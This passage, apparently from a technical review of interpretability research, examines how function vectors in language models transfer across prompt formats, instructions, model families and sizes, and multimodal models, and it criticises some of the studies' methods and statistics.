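Todd and colleagues built every function vector from prompts in one question-and-answer format. A vector built this way also works on prompts in many other formats, including ordinary sentences. But vectors built for the same task from prompts in different formats can be almost unrelated, which seems to conflict with the first result.

### Other templates

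Todd and colleagues wrote 20 more templates. One uses "Input:" and "Output:", another puts an arrow between the two words, and another labels them "x:" and "f(x):". They kept the vectors from the original layout and injected them into GPT-J on prompts in the new ones. Average accuracy over the six main tasks, in per cent, was:

| | Shuffled-label, no vector | Shuffled-label, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
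|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| 20 other templates | 32.3 | 76.2 | 6.2 | 40.0 |

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes the results for the original template and the other templates as similar, which slightly overstates how close they are. On zero-shot prompts, the vector adds 52 points in the original template and 34 in the others, about a third less. The standard deviation also rises from 1.7 points to 16.7, which suggests that the vectors work much worse in some of the new settings.

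### Ordinary sentences

A harder test puts the query into running text. Given the prompt 'The word "limitless", means', GPT-J normally continues with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it writes "finite". Across five such sentences, GPT-J produced the expected antonym in 46.0% to 67.7% of cases with the vector and in at most 2.7% without it.

The vector can override what the prompt calls for. One of the five sentences, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", calls for a synonym, but the antonym vector still produced antonyms 52.7% of the time. For example, when x was "erroneous", GPT-J continued with "correct" instead of "wrong".

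These percentages are not directly comparable with the zero-shot ones. Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every token the model generated, and they counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens.

The other tasks transferred too, but unevenly. The French vector scored between 19.0% and 51.2%, and the plural vector between 36.0% and 82.9%. Both did worst on "When I think of x, I usually", as did the vectors for past tenses and capitalising. This sentence needs a verb before the answer, and the model may add other words as well. With the Spanish vector, for example, GPT-J continued the prompt for "shoes" with "pense sobre zapatos", putting its own next words into Spanish before it translated the query. If it had added slightly more text first, the answer would have fallen outside the five tokens and counted as a failure, even though the model was producing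 Spanish.

### Every template against every other

These tests all use vectors extracted from prompts in one layout. Nadaf also varied the layout used for extraction, with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and injected it into the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task for each model, or 4,032 across 12 tasks and six models.

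Changing the template generally had little effect on accuracy. In the Llama 3.1 base model, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% within the same template and 74.4% across templates. It fell from 66.5% to 63.2% for capital cities and from 89.2% to 79.3% for past tenses. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%.

Nadaf also found that a vector transfers hardly any better when it resembles the one extracted from the target template. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in accuracy across templates, depending on the model, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. How well a vector worked in its own template predicted transfer much better than similarity did.

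Nadaf's test is easier than the one on GPT-J because all of its templates name the task. The templates also all require a free-form answer, so the test leaves out the change of format that matters most.

### Multiple-choice questions

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) compared function vectors for antonyms and for categories ("table" → "furniture") in two Llama 3.1 models. Vectors from open-ended prompts, where the model must supply the word, grouped by concept even when the prompts were in different languages, but those from multiple-choice prompts grouped together regardless of concept.

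The same three researchers extended the comparison in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. A multiple-choice prompt lists four words labelled (a) to (d) under each input, and the model has to give the letter of the right one. There were 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

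The function vector for each prompt was the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) across all three formats. For a given concept, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Vectors from the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama model.

The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of a letter such as "(d)", so the letters don't explain the grouping. Three heads in the larger Llama model ranked in the top ten for each of the three formats. On multiple-choice prompts, their outputs distinguished the concepts from one another, but for the same concept they were nearly orthogonal to the same heads' outputs on open-ended prompts. The vectors therefore differ between formats not only because the formats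 use different heads, but also because the same heads produce different outputs.

#### How much near-orthogonal vectors can share

*Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". It reasons that a concept shared between formats should show up in the cosine similarity, but the figure of 0.90 makes this a weak test.

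Suppose that each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a format part $g_f$ and a concept part $c_t$, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. Two different concepts in the same format then have the cosine

$$(g_f + c_t)\cdot(g_f + c_{t'}) = |g_f|^2$$

If this is 0.90, only 0.10 remains for $|c_t|^2$. The same concept in two formats has the cosine

$$(g_f + c_t)\cdot(g_{f'} + c_t) = |c_t|^2 = 0.10$$

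This corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, even though the concept part is identical in both formats. (The reported average includes some pairs with the same concept, but this barely changes the result.) Near-orthogonality therefore shows that the format dominates the vector, not that the model represents "antonym" differently in the two formats. A fairer test would subtract each format's average vector before comparing.

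### Choosing heads by similarity

The three researchers used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, to look for heads that respond to the concept regardless of the prompt's format. For each head, they made a table of the cosine similarities between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They made a second table with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two tables.

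Here is a small case with four prompts and invented similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plural open, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
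| Plural open, antonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Head A has $\rho = 1$ because its outputs are most alike when the concept matches, while head B has $\rho = -0.5$ because its outputs depend on the format. The score is computed without intervening on the model or using the correct answer, so a head can rank first without affecting the model's output.

A concept vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs. These heads are mostly different from the AIE heads, though they lie in much the same layers. The top 20 heads in the two rankings have one head in common in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B. The overlap is larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 have 28 heads in common, while chance would give about ten.

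Ranking heads by AIE on more varied prompts does not identify the concept heads either. When Opiełka and colleagues added French and multiple-choice prompts to those used to compute the AIE ranking for antonyms, 89 of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

Their earlier paper also found a limit to concept vectors, since no set of heads represented "previous" and "next" consistently across formats. But the formats differed so much that a model could reasonably treat them as separate tasks. One asked for the day after Monday, and another for the word that follows an asterisk in a jumbled row.

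### Steering with the two kinds of vector

*Causality ≠ Invariance* compares the vectors on prompts that mix two tasks. One prompt contains three antonym examples and two translations from English to French, followed by the query "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 (70B) assigns a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to the antonym "sweet".

The researchers then added antonym vectors extracted from each format. The table lists the tokens that gained most, with the gain in percentage points:

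| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| Open-ended French | su (+31), dou (+27) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. The function vector from French prompts therefore conveys the right relation but also the wrong language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly conveys the bracket before an answer letter.

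The pull towards French seems to come from a general signal for a foreign language. Function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. This fits the decoding results for GPT-J, where the French, German and Spanish vectors decoded to nearly the same unreadable tokens. The effect was large only in the two bigger models.

The prompt determines the output language when a concept vector is applied. In a further test with Spanish antonyms and translations into English, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model to Spanish antonyms.

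Across all concepts, function vectors had the larger effect when the prompt formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. But concept vectors did almost nothing on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task that the examples already suggest but apparently cannot trigger one without examples, so they cannot replace function vectors.

The comparison also used unusual function vectors. The researchers chose one number of heads and one multiplier for each model. For the larger Llama, they used five heads and a multiplier of ten, whereas the usual 2% rule would have given about 100 heads. For the smaller Llama, they used only one head. Multiplying by ten enlarges the format part of the vector along with the rest, so an ordinary function vector might promote the bracket less strongly.

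#### Patching from one format into another

Another experiment in the paper suggests that outputs from multiple-choice prompts do carry a usable task signal. The researchers patched head outputs from prompts in one format, one head at a time, into corrupted prompts in another. With outputs from multiple-choice prompts, the best head in the larger Llama raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 41 points with outputs from open-ended French prompts.

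In the other direction, outputs from open-ended prompts raised the right answer on multiple-choice prompts by at most 2 points. Choosing a letter takes extra steps, such as comparing the options, and one head's output from an open-ended prompt may not help much with those.

The 23-point gain may not come entirely from the signal for the task, such as antonyms or plurals. Patching also removes the head's original output on the corrupted prompt, which may have been misleading. Repeating the experiment with multiple-choice outputs for the *wrong* concept would show how much of the gain comes from removing that original output.

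### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also specify a task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* extracts vectors from such instructions and compares them with vectors from examples, using 50 tasks and 12 Llama and OLMo models. A large Llama model wrote the instructions, and Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each task. To rank the heads, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text: random tokens of similar probability, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They used the top 20 heads for both kinds of vector.

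In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Writing the instruction in the prompt works much better, giving about 85% accuracy in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B). The base version of that model gained little from its vectors, at least when they were injected at the standard depth, one third of the way through the model.

The top 20 heads found with instructions were mostly different from those found with examples. The two sets shared seven heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 (3B) and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 (8B). Two random sets would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce. Part of the difference may come from the ranking method, since AIE and relevance-based selection choose mostly different heads even from identical instructions.

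Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. This could mean that they contain complementary information, but some of the benefit comes from making a larger addition, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

#### Whether one set of heads is more general

Davidson and colleagues also built some vectors from the instruction heads' outputs on example prompts, and others from the example heads' outputs on instruction prompts. Both kinds did worse than the normal vectors, which use matching heads and prompts, but the first kind mostly did better than the second. The researchers infer that instruction heads play some part in learning from examples, while example heads are less useful for following instructions.

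The heads' causal scores give a less clear picture. The instruction heads have larger absolute effects on example prompts than the example heads have on instruction prompts, but the top-ranked heads for examples also have larger effects than the top-ranked heads for instructions. The order reverses when effects are measured relative to the top-ranked heads for each kind of prompt. Across the four main Llama models, the instruction heads have 16% to 25% of the example heads' average effect on example prompts, while the example heads have 28% to 50% of the instruction heads' average effect on instruction prompts. The accuracy results are hard to attribute to the heads alone, because the two combinations also differ in the source of the outputs.

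Different heads can produce the same vector, because all heads add to the same residual stream. For the heads in both rankings, Davidson and colleagues found that outputs on instructions and on examples were more alike in later layers. They acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

### Two separate properties

The results are compatible because *using* a vector in many formats is different from *extracting* the same vector in many formats. Let $v_f$ be the vector that a task yields in format $f$, and let $A(v_f, g)$ be its accuracy when injected into a prompt in format $g$. Todd and colleagues kept $f$ fixed and varied $g$. The comparison of open-ended and multiple-choice prompts tests whether the vectors $v_f$ and $v_{f'}$ are alike, rather than how accurate they are.

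Even if every format yielded the same vector, that vector could still fail on some prompts. Two quite different vectors can also both work, because later layers may respond to them in the same way. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but a component that responds only to the sum of the two numbers responds equally to both.

The evidence suggests that function vectors work across a wide range of prompt formats, as long as the prompt calls for a freely written answer. GPT-J's vectors work in new templates and in ordinary sentences, though somewhat less well, and Nadaf's vectors work across differently worded requests. There is little evidence that function vectors also work for multiple-choice questions.

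The evidence suggests that the vector varies with the prompt format. Switching from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts changes most of the vector, and switching the language adds a foreign-language signal in the larger models. Instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads, although their vectors may overlap more than the heads do. All the formats may still share a smaller task component.

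The prompt's format matters when detecting which task a model is performing by comparing its internal state with a stored function vector. If the vector was extracted from open-ended examples, this method could miss the same task in a multiple-choice question. Davidson and colleagues expect similar trouble with prompts that mix examples and instructions or disguise the task.

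## Consistency across model families and sizes

Function vectors are specific to the model they were extracted from, because each model learns its internal coordinates separately. A GPT-J antonym vector can be added to the residual stream of the smallest Llama 2, since both models' streams have 4,096 dimensions, but there is no reason to expect Llama 2 to produce antonyms as a result. Comparing models therefore means repeating the whole procedure in each one and checking whether it finds similar heads at similar depths, with similar effects.

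### The five original models

Todd and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-J, the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and three sizes of Llama 2:

| Model | Heads | Heads in the vector | Injection layer | Highest AIE | Zero-shot accuracy with the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 (2.2%) | 9 of 28 | 0.053 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 (1.8%) | 15 of 44 | – | 57.1 |
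| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 (2.0%) | 11 of 32 | 0.047 | – |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 (3.1%) | 14 of 40 | – | – |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 (2.0%) | 26 of 80 | 0.037 | 83.8 |

A dash marks a value that appears only in a plot. The accuracies are averages over the six main tasks and count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples.

The broad pattern is the same in all five models. A few heads, mostly in middle layers, have much larger effects than the rest, and the vector works best when added in an early or middle layer. Without the vector, the three models with reported averages answer only 5.5% to 8.2% of zero-shot prompts correctly. On shuffled-label prompts, the vector raises accuracy from 32.5% to 90.7% in GPT-NeoX and from 52.3% to 96.5% in the largest Llama 2.

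Late injection fails at a similar relative depth across models. Accuracy drops about two thirds of the way through GPT-J, around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Todd and colleagues describe the drop as sharpest in the largest models. This may be partly because the vector also works best in those models, so accuracy has further to fall.

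The depth of the heads varies somewhat between models. In GPT-NeoX they cluster in layers 10 to 20 of 44, roughly 23% to 45% of the way through the network. Most of GPT-J's lie between 29% and 54%.

#### Weaker heads, stronger vectors

The highest AIE of any head falls from 0.053 in GPT-J to 0.037 in the largest Llama 2, even though the complete function vector is more effective in the larger model. Todd and colleagues note that the larger model also has more heads, so each head may contribute a smaller share of the effect.

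A patch also has less room to improve the larger model, which already answers 52.3% of shuffled-label prompts correctly, compared with 39.1% for GPT-J. The possible gain is therefore 47.7 percentage points rather than 60.9. Reducing GPT-J's top score in the same proportion gives about 0.042, which would account for most of the fall. This estimate is rough because AIE measures probability rather than accuracy. Todd and colleagues also computed AIE over all the abstractive tasks that each model could do, so the set of tasks may differ between models.

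Size alone does not explain why the vector works so well in the largest Llama 2. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J, yet the vector's accuracy differs by at most half a point between them. Both models' training data contained fewer than 500 billion tokens, while Llama 2's contained two trillion. The amount of training data could therefore matter as much as the number of parameters.

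### Scaling within Llama 2

Comparing sizes of Llama 2 holds the amount of training data constant. Todd and colleagues state accuracies for two of the sizes on tasks that require the model to take the last item of a list and transform it. These figures, in per cent, include queries that the model gets wrong even with examples:

| Transformation of the last item | 13B, vector | 13B, ten examples | 70B, vector | 70B, ten examples |
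|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 26 | 53 | 43 | 67 |
| Capitalise the word | 63 | 94 | 93 | 99 |
| Capital city | 73 | 86 | 91 | 81 |
| English to French | 32 | 75 | 13 | 84 |
| Past tense | 22 | 96 | 93 | 98 |
| Plural | 43 | 89 | 69 | 98 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 89 | 85 | 60 | 67 |
| Company that makes a product | 44 | 47 | 34 | 49 |

The vector works better in the larger model on five of the eight tasks. The improvement on past tenses is striking because both models do that task almost perfectly when given examples. The smaller model can clearly form past tenses after an item is selected, but its vector rarely makes it do so.

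In French translation, by contrast, the larger model is better at the task with examples, but its vector is much worse. Translation is also weak on ordinary zero-shot prompts. Todd and colleagues note low accuracy for GPT-NeoX and the largest Llama 2 in particular, although the vector still improves greatly on the baseline. One possible cause is that AIE is averaged across tasks, which can leave out heads that matter mainly for translation.

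Composing task vectors by addition and subtraction does not work steadily better as models get larger either. In the 13-billion model, the composed vector for naming the last country's capital did much worse than the direct one. In the 70-billion model, composed vectors matched or beat direct ones on all eight tasks, though never by more than 8 points. With only two sizes, it is hard to tell whether this difference reflects scale or chance differences between the models.

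### Pythia and GPT-2

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt scored every head in twelve models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 2. They have 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 48 to 1,200 heads.

The function vector heads, again the top 2% by AIE, generally lie slightly deeper than the top 2% of induction heads, which cluster in early-middle layers. In seven of the twelve models the two groups have no head in common, and in the others they share 5% to 15%. The groups are small, so 5% to 15% is only one to three heads out of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads, and in the smallest Pythia each group is a single head. Despite the low overlap, function vector heads tend to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

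Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and that the gap was wider in larger models.

#### Scores that do not follow size

The AIE scores show no clear trend with size across the twelve models. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the highest scores, while Pythia 70M and Llama 2 (7B) have very low ones. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width matters, which is the length of the vector a head produces before the output matrix expands it. The width is 256 in Pythia 1B and 128 in Pythia 1.4B, but only 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. A wider head could carry more information about the task.

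Head width seems to explain the unusually high scores better than the number of heads does. Pythia 1B has only 128 heads, so each might do a larger share of the computation, which could also raise its scores. But Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 384 heads in 24 layers, and only 1.4B, whose heads are twice as wide, has unusually high scores. However, 1.4B also has more than three times as many parameters as 410M.

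Neither explanation fits Llama 2, which has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia 6.9B, and equally wide heads, but very low scores. The low scores are also surprising because Todd and colleagues reported a top AIE of 0.047 for the same model, not far below GPT-J's. Yin and Steinhardt included extractive tasks in their average, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested the vectors on shuffled-label prompts from 40 tasks. In most models, the vector restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling. Pythia 2.8B was the exception. They again suspect that narrow heads are the cause, since its heads have 80 dimensions each, compared with 128 in models of similar size.

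The proposed rule that wide heads relative to the model's size predict strong function vectors does not explain well why the vector works in Pythia 6.9B but not in Pythia 2.8B. Relative to the total number of parameters, Pythia 2.8B has the wider heads. Relative to the residual stream, the heads of both models have the same width, one thirty-second of the stream. In every model, the test used the top 2% of heads and injected the vector one third of the way through the layers. The vector might work in Pythia 2.8B with more heads or a different injection layer.

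#### When the heads appear in training

EleutherAI released copies of each Pythia model saved during training. In all seven sizes, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appear around step 16,000 and continue to strengthen until the end. Many function vector heads had high induction scores at first, which declined as their AIE rose. The heads that ended up as the strongest induction heads had low AIEs throughout.

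Yin and Steinhardt think induction may be an early step towards the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they attend to a wider range of tokens. Suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form would help decide between these explanations, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

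Adler and colleagues found a compatible timeline in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, replacing every head with a fixed approximation of its average behaviour in ordinary text did not make the model worse at predicting text. Such averages cannot represent the task that a particular prompt demonstrates. The approximation began to fail around the time induction appeared.

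### Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen

Causal effects are also concentrated in a few heads in newer models. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, including a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 (2B), the ten heads that Adler and colleagues selected by AIE are in the middle layers (12 to 15 of 26). The heads that Yanaka and Yamamoto identified in Qwen3-4B extend into late layers, perhaps because their tasks are extractive.

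Vectors from these families also work on zero-shot prompts. Adler and colleagues showed this in Gemma 2 (2B), and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* used zero-shot injection to test vectors from single prompts in three Gemma 2 and three Llama 3 models. Pham and colleagues extracted working vectors from written instructions, rather than few-shot examples, in two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. Their results support the general approach but do not directly replicate the few-shot experiment.

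There is less evidence about the late drop. Yang and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 (8B). In Gemma 2, the search for single-prompt vectors stops too early to test for it, and Nadaf's search of whole Gemma models used a different kind of vector.

#### Different protocols

Even within one paper, the settings can vary a great deal between models. These are the ones used in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*:

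| Model | Heads | Heads in the vector | Last layer searched | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 208 | 20 (9.6%) | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 672 | 20 (3.0%) | 13 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 1,472 | 70 (4.8%) | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 512 | 20 (3.9%) | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 672 | 50 (7.4%) | 19 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1,024 | 50 (4.9%) | 22 | 24 |

A vector built from nearly 10% of the heads and multiplied by up to 25 is a different intervention from GPT-J's, which uses 2% of the heads at their original strength. Taking the best result over many layers and multipliers also tends to give a higher figure than fixing one layer in advance, which is what Todd and colleagues did in their main comparison.

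The definition of a function vector varies between studies even for the same model. For Llama 3.1 (8B), *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* uses 50 heads, Pham and colleagues use 20, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* uses one in its steering experiments. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also measures changes in probability on prompts that mix two tasks, so its results cannot be compared with zero-shot accuracies.

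Todd and colleagues' main results exclude queries that the model gets wrong when given ten examples, so two models can have the same score even if one is much better at the tasks. A fair comparison between families would use the same tasks, prompts and scoring, and the same rule for choosing the number of heads, the layer and the multiplier.

### Models that process images

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* applies the procedure to OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models with about 4 billion parameters that take both images and text. Each prompt shows an image and names one object, and the model has to name another object with a certain relation to it, such as the one above it. The researchers patch heads in the model's language-processing part, after it has received information from the image.

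Again, a few heads in intermediate layers are influential. On artificial images, the vector works best at around layer 19. In OpenFlamingo, vectors extracted from artificial images also work on photographs, about as well as vectors extracted from photographs do.

The gains from the original vectors are small, partly because the models can hardly do the task. With four examples, OpenFlamingo answers 9.7% of queries about artificial images correctly and Qwen3-VL 26.8%. In a test with unfamiliar objects, OpenFlamingo scored 11% with the vectors and Qwen3-VL 23.3%, each about two points higher than with few-shot prompts. Training the vectors on correct answers, with the model's weights fixed, raised accuracy to 13.6% and 72.2%. Qwen3-VL can therefore use a much better vector than the one its heads produce from examples.

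The same extraction procedure produces differently arranged vectors for the four directions (above, below, left and right) in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. In OpenFlamingo, every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so the component they share is much larger than their differences. In Qwen3-VL, the similarities range from −0.02 to 0.56. The correlation between the two models' similarities is −0.38, but four vectors give only six pairs, too few to establish that the relationship is really negative.

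### Other architectures and reasoning models

When the input includes images, the vectors still come from attention heads in a transformer. None of the experiments above includes a state-space model, a hybrid or a mixture-of-experts model, so they don't show whether the findings extend to those designs.

A pure state-space model has no attention heads. It carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token, so an experimenter would have to choose another mediator, such as part of that state. A hybrid model combines state-space layers with attention layers. An experimenter could rank its heads in the usual way, but the ranking would miss any task information that reaches the last token through the state-space layers.

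Mixture-of-experts models would need the least adaptation. They usually replace each feed-forward network with several networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The attention heads remain, so the causal measurement could run unchanged. However, the injected vector might also affect the answer by changing which experts the router selects in later layers.

The AIE is hard to measure in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It depends on the probability of the correct answer immediately after the prompt, but at that point a reasoning model normally starts writing these steps. An experimenter could force an immediate answer, but this would not test the model in its normal use. Measuring the final answer instead would require generating a full response for every patched head, which would take far more compute. The experimenter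 would also have to decide whether to inject the vector once or at every generated token.

### Closed models

Outsiders cannot run the procedure on a model with private weights, because every step requires access to the model's internal values. Commercial interfaces typically return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

An outsider can still compare a closed model's accuracy on correct and shuffled examples. This shows how much the model depends on the pairing of inputs and outputs. It doesn't show which components use that pairing or whether the model condenses it into a vector, because models with different internal mechanisms could give identical answers. The developer's researchers could run the full test, or the developer could offer an interface that lets others read and change internal values without downloading the weights.
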